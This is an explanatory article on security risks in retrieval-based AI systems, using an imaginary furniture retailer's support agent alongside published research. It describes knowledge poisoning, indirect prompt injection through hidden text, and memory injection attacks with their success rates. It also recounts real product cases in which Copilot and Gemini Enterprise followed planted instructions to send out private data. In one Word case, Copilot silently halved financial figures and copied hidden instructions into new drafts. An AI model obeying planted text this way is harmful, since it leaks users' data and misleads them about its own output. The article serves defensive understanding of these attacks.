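# Security risks from unreviewed content in retrieval-based AI systems

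## What is a retrieval-based AI system, and what counts as unreviewed content?

A retrieval-based AI system combines a language model with a collection of text that the system searches while it works. A model on its own has only what it learned in training, which leaves out a company's private documents and anything written since. Researchers proposed the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. The system fetches passages from a knowledge store, such as a wiki, help centre, shared drive or memory of past sessions, and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. A company can then change the answers by editing a document, without retraining the model.

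The same convenience creates a security problem, because anyone who can write to the store can influence the system. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and their central point is that an attacker can steer the system's output without changing the model or the prompt that the user sees.

### A support agent

An imaginary online furniture retailer has put an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to take actions, on its support desk. The agent answers customers by chat and email. It searches the help-centre wiki, which staff write, and the archive of past tickets, which holds customers' messages, the replies, and the notes that support staff left for one another. It also has tools to look up a customer's record, send an email and issue a refund.

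Three teams work on the system. The content team writes, updates and retires the wiki articles. The security team manages access, watches for attacks, runs tests and responds to incidents. The platform team's engineers built the agent. They chose the model, wrote its standing instructions, connected it to the wiki and the tickets, and gave it its tools. The support staff and customers who wrote the archived tickets belong to none of these teams.

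Products on sale already combine these parts. Fin, the support agent sold by the software company Intercom, can draw on help-centre articles, PDFs, public websites and past agent conversations, according to Intercom's *Knowledge Sources* (2023). Intercom's help pages also describe Fin updating customer details in outside systems, checking whether an order qualifies for a refund and completing the refund.

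### From document to prompt

Long before a customer asks a question, a connector (a small program that links two systems) copies documents from the places where people write them. It runs on a schedule, so the copy can lag behind the original. Sher writes in *Add your content for Fin AI Agent*, a guide for Intercom's customers, that Fin re-reads public websites once a week.

Next, the system splits each document into chunks, typically one or a few paragraphs long. Smaller chunks make search more precise and bring in less irrelevant text, but they lose context. This matters to anyone who reviews pages, because if an editor writes "superseded, see new policy" at the top of an article, that line may end up in a different chunk from the old rule, and the search can return the rule without the warning.

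An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors alongside the text. Copying, splitting and encoding the text is called indexing.

When a customer writes in, the system encodes the question with the same embedding model and compares the result with every stored vector, or with a well-chosen subset. A common measure is cosine similarity:

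sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a chunk's vector. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system puts the k highest-scoring chunks into the prompt. In the basic vector-search tool that *A-RAG* (2026) describes, k defaults to 5.

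Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a customer of the furniture retailer writes, "My lamp arrived broken, can I have my money back?", and the question's vector is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

| Chunk | Where it comes from | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lamp arrived with a cracked base. Gave the money back as a one-off, return window had closed." | Staff note in a past ticket | (3, 4, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
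| "Customers may return damaged goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery." | Wiki, refund policy | (2, 2, 1) | 14 / (5 × 3) | 0.93 |
| "Standard delivery takes three to five working days." | Wiki, delivery page | (0, 3, 4) | 9 / (5 × 5) | 0.36 |

With k set to 2, the prompt includes the ticket note and the policy but not the delivery page. The note comes first because its wording is closest to the customer's. The formula doesn't include who wrote a chunk, when they wrote it, or whether anyone approved it. The system filters on these only if engineers choose to add filters for them.

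Many agents now use keyword search instead of vector search, or alongside it. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a command that finds exact strings in files, on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep generally gave more accurate answers, although the scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that uses no vector database. It runs search commands in a Linux shell, reads the results and tries other words. This matters for security because an agent that searches a live folder has no indexing step at which someone could hold a document back, so it can find a file as soon as a colleague saves it.

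The text in the store can also be written by a language model. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) at Airbnb used one to write about 2,700 wiki pages summarising 2,881 internal support articles. Their agent searches these pages by both keyword and vector, follows the links to the underlying articles, and drafts guidance, which a human specialist always reviews.

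### One stream of text

After the search, the platform team's software assembles a prompt from the standing instructions ("you are a support agent for a furniture retailer"), the customer's question and the chosen chunks, usually with labels or tags around each part. The software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as a single sequence. Every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between an instruction and a retrieved document.

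Older software can separate instructions from data. If a database engine receives a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, it will never run the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Labels around each part of the text are useful, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they are not a hard security boundary.

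Filtering text for suspicious words seems a poor defence, because instructions and data share much of their vocabulary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the prompts' vocabulary also occurred in the messages, depending on how the text was split into tokens. Any two large bodies of English would probably overlap in a similar way, and the finding does not prove that a model could never learn to tell instructions from data by context.

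Developers instead rely on training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Developers outrank users, and tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not yet fully meet this target.

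The rule also deliberately allows a developer or user to delegate authority to a piece of text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the assistant to follow a customer's saved preferences only for style. The preferences include requests to end with a thank-you line and to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for. The assistant should include the thank-you and refuse the discount. To do this, it has to work out for itself which requests in one short passage are authorized.

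In *RAG security*, a consultant's account of retrieval projects, Schneider (2026) describes a "trust paradox" in which many organisations filter what users type but leave documents unfiltered because they count as internal data, though both enter the same prompt. This is one practitioner's observation, not a survey finding, but the habit is easy to understand, since anyone can use the chat box while the wiki requires a login. Trusting the documents may even be reasonable when only careful colleagues can write to the store. It is less reasonable for the furniture retailer's ticket archive, since any customer can add to it by sending a complaint.

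### When the system can act

A system that only answers questions can mislead someone, but that person may still notice and ask again. An agent with tools can act on the same passage by sending a refund or an email to the wrong person. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that anyone who can steer the model has direct access to all its tools. Separating tools that read from tools that write helps, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does this in a test environment for business agents. Its support agent can look up customers and search the knowledge base freely, but it must pass policy gates before it creates a case. These gates reject, among other things, requests from people whose identity nobody has verified.

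Tools also weaken the idea that a model should treat retrieved text purely as information, because a company connects its wiki to a support agent largely so that the agent will follow the procedures in it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank that works this way. Its 698 documents mix product facts, such as fees and interest rates, with internal procedures for closing accounts or replacing cards. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding the documents that mention them. In one scenario, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's written policy requires the agent to cancel it. An agent that ignored instructions in retrieved text would get this wrong. Similarly, the furniture retailer's agent should obey the refund policy in the wiki but not instructions in a ticket, even though both arrive as chunks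 in the same prompt.

### What a review is a review of

In most offices, a reviewed page is one that a colleague has read and approved. For a page that a model will retrieve, this definition doesn't specify what the colleague approved it for, and there are at least five possibilities.

Accuracy is whether the text is true, and currency is whether it is still true. Accurate text can become outdated when a product or policy changes. *AvalancheBench* (2026) simulates a software company's support documents before and after a product release, including partial, outdated and conflicting versions of the same guidance. Customers with the same login fault complain of "SMS fallback" before the release and a "backup code loop" after it. The data are invented, so they don't show how common these problems are.

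A page can also be correct and up to date but wrong to show to the person asking, because they lack permission to see it. Zendesk (2026), another maker of support software, told customers in June that its AI agents would begin to apply the viewing permissions on help-centre articles. Under the older set-up, an imported article was either public or private to everyone. The company kept an optional exception, a connector that makes articles available to the AI agent while hiding them from both customers and employees.

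Whether content is safe for a model to read is a newer concern, and an editor can easily miss it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

The last is authority to direct an action, meaning whether the agent should do what the text describes. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket in which a customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. The ticket is a genuine record of what the customer wrote, but it doesn't entitle the customer to either. Some companies write down which texts do carry authority. The support knowledge base described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) comes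 with a source map that states what each document covers and which one takes precedence when two conflict. That knowledge base has twelve files. Keeping such a map would be much harder for a wiki of several thousand pages, and it is difficult to imagine one for a ticket archive.

Items from the furniture retailer's store show how the five can diverge.

| Item | Accurate | Current | Any customer may see it | Safe for a model to read | May direct a refund |
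|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's refund policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's refund policy, never retired | When written | No | Yes | Yes | No longer |
| Staff page on spotting refund fraud | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff note on the one-off lamp refund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manufacturer's care guide with hidden text aimed at AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

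Unreviewed content is text that an AI system can retrieve although nobody has approved it for that use. Even if three editors had approved the care guide for human readers, it would still be unreviewed in this sense unless someone had also approved it for retrieval by an AI system. The consultancy Forrester makes the related point in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that documents written for people, who can interpret an ambiguous sentence, are not sufficient input for an agent.

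Some products require a decision separate from publication. In Fin, Sher explains, publishing an article does not make it available to the agent; someone must also turn on a switch for it. The switch shows that a colleague approved the article, but not which of the five questions they considered. Even a careful check may cover only one of those questions. Bako and colleagues used a second, stronger model to check all 3,168 links between Airbnb's machine-written pages and the source articles. The model rated about 96% of the links relevant and supported, and the team corrected the rest. Their software also rejects any quotation that does not match its source article word for word. Both checks test fidelity to the source articles, so an exact quotation from an outdated article passes the second.

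## How does a document in the store change what the system says or does?

A stored document can affect an AI system in three ways. The model may treat a false statement as fact. It may follow an instruction in the document as though the user had written it. Or it may rely on text that is outdated or was written for another purpose.

Suppose somebody adds a passage to the furniture retailer's document store that gives customers a year to return a lamp, when the real limit is 30 days. The agent learned nothing about the retailer's policy in training, so it has little to check the passage against. It tells customers they have a year, and if it can use the refund tool, it may also refund late returns. Planting text to cause this is called knowledge poisoning. The passage changes what the agent does without containing an instruction, because the agent applies whatever policy it finds.

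Indirect prompt injection, as in the CV with the hidden line, relies on a command instead. The command can be unrelated to the customer's question, such as an instruction to email a customer's record to an outside address.

Documents written in good faith can cause wrong answers. Last year's refund policy was correct when someone wrote it, and the staff note about the one-off lamp refund is still true of that one customer. An injected command, by contrast, is almost always deliberate. A false statement can be a mistake or an attack, since an employee who types 300 days instead of 30 produces much the same passage as an attacker would. But an attacker can also tailor the text to the questions customers ask and add more copies.

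These differences matter for defence because OpenAI's rule that retrieved text has no authority by default addresses commands in that text, but not false information. A model that followed the rule perfectly would still treat a false refund period as information and pass it on to the customer.

### What a planted passage has to achieve

The usual way of analysing knowledge poisoning comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker picks M target questions and a wrong answer for each, then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

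success rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[ answer(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the original store and Γ is the set of planted passages. For each question Qᵢ, the search returns the top k passages from the two combined, and the model answers from them. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is Rᵢ, the one the attacker chose, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of target questions on which the attacker succeeds.

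Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The retrieval condition requires the search to return the passage among the top k results for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when that passage is the only one in the prompt. The generation condition is a simplification, because a real prompt usually contains other passages too. A passage that works alone probably has a better chance of working alongside others, but the model can still answer from a correct passage instead.

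The conditions can also conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would match it very well but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. The first resembles the question, and in the basic version it is the question itself. The second is a false account of about 30 words that GPT-4 wrote. They also planted each part separately, along with a version that used a command, and the results show why an attacker must meet both conditions. The figures below are for one set of questions, with five passages planted and five retrieved per question.

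| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the chosen answer to that question | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

On a second set of questions, the false account alone succeeded every time, because the search found it without help. So a plainly written false statement sometimes needs no tuning, and an honest mistake could have the same effect. The command succeeded on 93% of the second set and 71% of a third set. These tests measured only whether the command changed an answer, not how often a model would send an email or issue a refund because a document told it to.

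Planted passages also had little effect on the answers to other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The system retrieved the basic version's passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An employee who tested the retailer's agent with a handful of ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

### Five passages among millions

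*PoisonedRAG* claims to be the first attack of this kind on RAG, and most later work uses it as a point of comparison. Zou and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They used three public question sets, each with its own store: Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia; and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million from web pages. They took 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers.

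The researchers tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. The main retriever, the part that searches the store, was an embedding model called Contriever. With five planted passages per question, the basic attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across the 24 combinations of model and question set, and passed 90% in 20 of them. Two other retrievers, a retrained Contriever and a model called ANCE, gave broadly similar results, with a low of 83%.

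The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. It counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, even when the model added that this answer was true only in an imaginary universe. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

The attacker in these tests knows the target question and can add passages to the store. In the basic version, the attacker cannot read the store, question the model, or use the retriever. These requirements are modest for someone who can guess what customers ask, except for write access to the store, which is assumed in the experiment. A version in which the attacker also knows the retriever's internal parameters did better in most cases.

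Five planted passages in a store of 2.7 million, about one in 536,000, can still affect the answer because the model receives only the top k passages retrieved. The attack's success therefore depends on how many of those k passages the attacker planted. Zou and colleagues varied this number on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage among the five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

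Enlarging the store did little to reduce the attack's success. The researchers built a chatbot on about 21 million passages of Wikipedia, nearly eight times as many as in the Natural Questions store, and the basic attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. Most of the extra passages were about other subjects and did not rank in the top five. Retrieving more passages reduced the attack's success more. With 50 retrieved and five planted, success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

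This makes the ticket archive a particular worry for the furniture retailer. An attacker who sends twenty complaints, each mentioning the same invented refund rule, may get twenty passages into the store, compared with one from a single wiki edit. Repetition probably has the same effect with honest text, so five forgotten copies of last year's policy could influence the answer more than the one current page.

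### When the attacker has only one passage

A test in which the attacker fills all five places favors the attacker. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that it shows whether a model will follow the only account it is given, while the harder problem is weighing conflicting evidence. Later attacks therefore tend to use a single document.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack called CorruptRAG. Its passage states the wrong answer and describes the right one as outdated, which gives the model a reason to discount every correct passage beside it. According to Korn, the reported success rate in the original tests was 95% to 97% on Natural Questions. Such wording is hard to forbid because genuine policy updates look the same. For example, a wiki page might announce that the return period used to be 60 days and is now 30, and the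 agent should believe it.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea into a short story. The document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and then attributes the new answer to several institutions. The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of the three sets that Zou and colleagues used, with Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in small open versions (four to eight billion parameters). With one document per question, it succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one passage, it succeeded on 22% to 46%.

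The comparison between attacks is informative, but the absolute rates are hard to apply to other settings, such as a large wiki with a single bad page. For Natural Questions, the store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages. The researchers planted the documents for all 100 questions in that same store, so nearly half of its contents were false. On average, 47% of the five passages retrieved for each question were planted, or more than two, although only one had been written for that question.

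The MS MARCO store was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages, and the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions. Since 61% to 63% of the answers were the attacker's, the planted document seems to have worked nearly every time it was retrieved, and retrieval was the main obstacle to the attack. The size of a store can therefore matter when a larger store contains more passages that compete on the same subject.

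Lu and colleagues also tried four retrievers with Llama 3, and the success rate ranged from 54% to 79%. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary a good deal between runs. With Llama 3 and the default retriever, the success rate was 88% on Natural Questions in the main test and 71% in the retriever test, under nominally the same settings.

### The design of the system

Most of these experiments use the simplest design, in which the system searches once and answers. In May 2026 Korn compared it with three others. The first is an agent that decides when to search again and can open particular documents. The second is a debate, in which a separate copy of the model reads each passage, the copies argue, and another copy writes the answer. The third is a recursive language model, which receives a large body of related text and writes code to search it and compare parts of it.

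All four designs used GPT-5-mini and Contriever, with 921 questions from Natural Questions and one planted document per question. The single-search and debate designs read ten passages. Korn tested a CorruptRAG passage and a plain false passage that GPT-5.2 wrote in an encyclopedic style. The last two columns below count only cases in which the design had answered the question correctly before the attack and the planted text reached it.

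| Design | Correct with a clean store | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agent's result is encouraging, though it took a median of 11 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for a single search. Korn suggests that repeated searching lets the agent compare sources and side with the majority. When CorruptRAG did fool the agent, 63% of its wrong answers repeated some of the attack's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% for the single search. Repeated searching may also expose the agent to a persuasive text more often.

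The recursive design's 24.4% is harder to interpret. That system typically had about 2,600 passages available instead of ten, so the planted passage may have had less influence simply because it was outnumbered. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from better reasoning. The design was also slow, at a median of about 80 seconds. The debate results are the least informative, because Korn's version failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean store.

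Korn also split CorruptRAG's advantage over the plain passage into the part due to better retrieval and the part due to more persuasive wording. The search almost always returned the CorruptRAG passage, while the single-search design retrieved the plain one for only about 61.5% of questions. In that design, CorruptRAG's success rate over all questions was 50 percentage points higher than the plain passage's. About 18 of those points came from retrieval and 32 from wording.

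Korn uses the plain passage to represent ordinary errors and stale documents. It is the closest these experiments come to the good-faith case, but it is an imperfect substitute. A model wrote it to support a particular wrong answer to a known question, whereas an outdated policy usually shares most of its wording with the page that replaced it. The search would probably return an old policy more than 61.5% of the time, and comparing sources would help the agent less in a wiki with more copies of the old version than the new one.

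### One page that many questions reach

An attacker doesn't always need to know what question a user will ask. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The agents' exact searches are hard to predict, but they often lead to the same few pages, such as a popular Reddit thread. An attacker can add a comment to that thread and wait for an agent to retrieve it.

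The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running GPT-4o-mini and searching through Google. They used 176 questions in 11 topic groups, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. For each topic, they chose the user-editable page that each system had retrieved most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, leaving the real web pages unchanged.

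| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the invented entity, if the page reached it | Report named it, over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which show the retrieval and generation conditions separately. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column. The range of 22% to 37% in the last column is more relevant for estimating how often users would see the planted name.

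The 13 words made up a large part of a short search snippet. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents still named the invented entity in their reports in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they retrieved an altered page, and in 18% to 31% of all runs.

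The results also depended on the topic. An invented roadside-assistance company got into the reports easily, while an invented cryptocurrency did much worse. For two groups of questions about supplements, the agents almost never retrieved the altered page. In a separate test with 460 more varied supplement questions, Co-STORM mentioned a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people tend to consult forums, so these rates don't describe web research in general. They did not attack commercial systems, which would have meant posting false content on the live web, but they did measure how often two of them cited user-generated pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that exposure depends heavily on which sources a system tends to select.

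Some pages in a company wiki are also retrieved more often than others. If the retailer's agent retrieves the general returns page for half of all customer questions, one bad edit to that page reaches far more people than a poisoned page about a single lamp.

### Saved memory

Some agents also save records of past work and retrieve them as examples for later tasks. This adds the user's question and the agent's own reasoning to the knowledge store, so a person can write to it just by using the agent.

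*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents that save past interactions and retrieve them as examples. Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false remark that A's data is now under B's name. The agent reasons from the remark, looks up B, and saves the question together with its reasoning. The attacker repeats this with a shorter remark each time. Because the agent retrieves its earlier records as examples, it keeps making the same substitution. Eventually it saves a record in which a question without the remark leads to the wrong patient. When a real user later asks about A, the agent retrieves that record and copies its steps.

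The planted record combines a false statement with a worked example, and the agent itself wrote the harmful part. A reviewer who read only the saved question would notice nothing odd.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for hospital records, online shopping and general knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agents retrieved three to five records each time. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the reasoning the attacker wanted, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led the agent to repeat it. Other papers often summarise the result as over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success. Injection success exceeded 95% in all six set-ups, but attack success exceeded 70% in only three, ranging from 57.0% for one hospital database to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

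*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) argues that these tests largely used idealised or controlled settings. The original paper gives some support for this. The hospital agents began with four genuine records in memory and the others with none. Roughly a quarter of the questions that filled the memory came from the attacker, not counting the repeats with shortened remarks. These conditions differ from those of a support agent that has handled thousands of genuine tickets.

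Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, but ended at 88.9% on the other and stayed near 98% for shopping. They suggest that the first database's questions were short and very alike, so genuine records about other patients crowded out the planted ones. If so, a large memory gives some protection mainly when many of its records resemble the target question.

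The attack also relies on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common in existing agents, and that an attacker could hijack an account if memories are separate. The retailer's ticket archive is shared by design so that the agent can learn from other customers' cases.

Newer memory systems often use a model to pick out facts from conversations and merge them with stored records, rather than saving whole conversations. This process might discard or rewrite a planted record. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get past it by planting one entry through a single exchange. The tests cover three such memory systems and recent models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) instead examines attacks in which an agent reads corrupted text through one of its tools and saves it during normal work. It also criticises an earlier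 attack that succeeded only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

### From the laboratory to a company's store

These percentages apply only after somebody has managed to write to the store or, in MINJA's case, after an attacker has decided to use the agent. To get the chance that a particular company will suffer an attack, one would have to multiply them by the likelihood of that first step, which the experiments don't estimate.

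The tests probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. The attacker usually knows the exact question, while customers phrase the same problem differently. But when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions, success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The type of answer may matter more. Korn found that the attack tended to succeed in every design on questions with very short answers, but less often when answers were longer and had several parts. A refund decision that depends on the date, the product and the damage may be more like these longer answers.

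Other features of the tests make defence look easier than it is. Most of the questions concern public facts, which the model may have learned in training and can weigh against a false passage. It has no such knowledge of a furniture shop's refund policy. Korn also kept only questions for which the search already returned a passage with the right answer, so every system had a correct passage to choose. A company wiki may have no correct page on a subject, which leaves the system nothing to choose over a false or outdated passage.

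The choice of models is another difficulty. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are several generations old, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small, and Lu and colleagues used even smaller ones. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Claude resisted poisoning markedly better than others, so the model does make a difference. But a stronger model can still only use the evidence it receives. If the wiki's only page on returns is wrong, even an excellent model has nothing in the prompt to correct it with.

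There is the least evidence about good-faith errors, which are probably the most common case in practice. Researchers have mostly measured what a determined attacker can do with text written for an attack. In Korn's test, a plain false passage that nobody had tuned for search still misled the single-search design about half the time once it was in the prompt. This is a reason to take ordinary errors seriously, but the test used invented Wikipedia facts, so its rate is a poor guide to how often the retailer's agent would apply last year's refund policy.

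## What has been demonstrated against products in use?

Most experiments on knowledge poisoning used stores and agents that researchers had set up themselves. Researchers have also attacked products that companies already pay for, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Atlassian's Rovo. In each case, they placed text where the product would read it, and the product then did something its user had not asked for, usually sending private data to an outside server.

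A demonstration like this proves that an attack worked on one date in one setup. It doesn't show how often the attack would work against other customers, or whether anyone has tried it on them. The useful details are who could write the text, how the system came to read it, what the system could then do, and what the vendor changed.

These cases are also a skewed sample. All of them are indirect prompt injections, probably because a stolen file proves a flaw much better than a wrong answer does. If a researcher got a support agent to misquote a refund policy, the vendor might not accept that its product was at fault, since the agent would only have repeated what was in its document store. The shortage of product cases about plain false statements is therefore weak evidence about how common such errors are.

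### An email that Copilot reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It can draw on the emails and files that its user has permission to open. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to steal data through Copilot. Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks, published the report on 3 December.

Anyone who could send an employee an email could have written the text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers call the attacks "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The term is slightly misleading, because the attacks worked only if Copilot retrieved and processed the email during an ordinary request.

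Once Copilot followed the instructions in the email, it could look up anything the employee could see. The researchers found three ways for the attacker to get that information out.

| What Copilot produced | What sent the data out | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| An answer containing an image whose web address included the data | Bing, when it fetched the image | 15 November |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address that included the data | Microsoft's background processing of the file | 11 November |
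| Python code | The code itself, from an isolated environment that was supposed to have no outside connection | 17 September |

Any one of these was enough, and the researchers did not run all three in a single attack. In the first two, the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's systems. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that in the second, the request could happen after the conversation had ended, because Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, where other software opened the address later.

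Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each patch took at least 28 days and at most 109. Microsoft's existing filter against indirect prompt injection did not stop these attacks. Punto Informatico reports that Copilot refused blunt commands but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

The same team had found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in 2025, while working for Aim Security, which Cato Networks later bought. Microsoft patched EchoLeak too, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The ReLeak flaw involving Python code, the only one with a full public record, scored 8.6.

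Cato's researchers conclude that Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak, which may be too harsh. For ReLeak they used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, which probably let them try a great many. A product that has become harder to attack can still fail a more thorough search. Cato also sells protection against such attacks. But it is hard to dispute that about a year and a half after EchoLeak, a stranger's email could again direct Copilot to send out an employee's data.

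### A shared document in a company's search

GeminiJack, a flaw that the security company Noma disclosed in December 2025, is closer to the furniture retailer's situation because the attacker's text could arrive as a document. The flaw was in Gemini Enterprise, a Google product that lets employees search and summarise their company's files, emails and calendars. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* reports that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email.

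The GeminiJack attack on Gemini Enterprise began when an employee ran a routine search. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the attack could have exposed emails, calendars and documents, and that Google has fixed the weakness in both Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product.

The attacker did not need to break into anything, because sharing a document with someone at another company and sending an invitation are both normal uses of Google Docs. Both features date from a time when a shared document could usually do no worse than mislead its reader.

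### A report that passes on its instructions

In the Word case, the planted text also copied itself into a new document, whereas the other cases end once the data has leaked. Håkon Måløy, who runs a blog on machine learning and statistics, published the finding on 28 July 2026 in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3*.

Måløy gives the example of an employee who is preparing a financial report and downloads a market analysis from a website they trust, unaware that someone has tampered with the site. The analysis contains hidden instructions. When the employee asks Copilot in Word to draft the report with the analysis as one of its sources, Copilot treats the instructions as part of the request.

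In the test, Copilot halved every financial figure in the draft. It also copied the full instructions into the new document in small white letters, and did not mention either change. Måløy then removed the original analysis and gave Copilot only the altered first-quarter report as a source for a second-quarter one. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Copilot halved the figures again and added the instructions to the end of the new draft.

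Errors of this kind could build up. If a company's true sales were $8 million, the first report would give $4 million, and a second report that halved the first one's figure would give $2 million. Someone who compared the two reports might notice the discrepancy, but the figure in the first report would already be wrong.

Copilot can use the malicious file without the employee choosing it. Copilot can search a user's OneDrive for relevant material, and Microsoft says that a draft can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched for a quarterly report and also retrieved the market analysis, which was stored outside the folder that held the other sources. The search still had to identify the file as relevant, so an attacker would need to write about a subject that the company's employees were likely to work on.

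As with the hidden line in the job applicant's CV, a human reader misses the white text but the model receives it, because Word removes color and font size before passing the document's text to the model.

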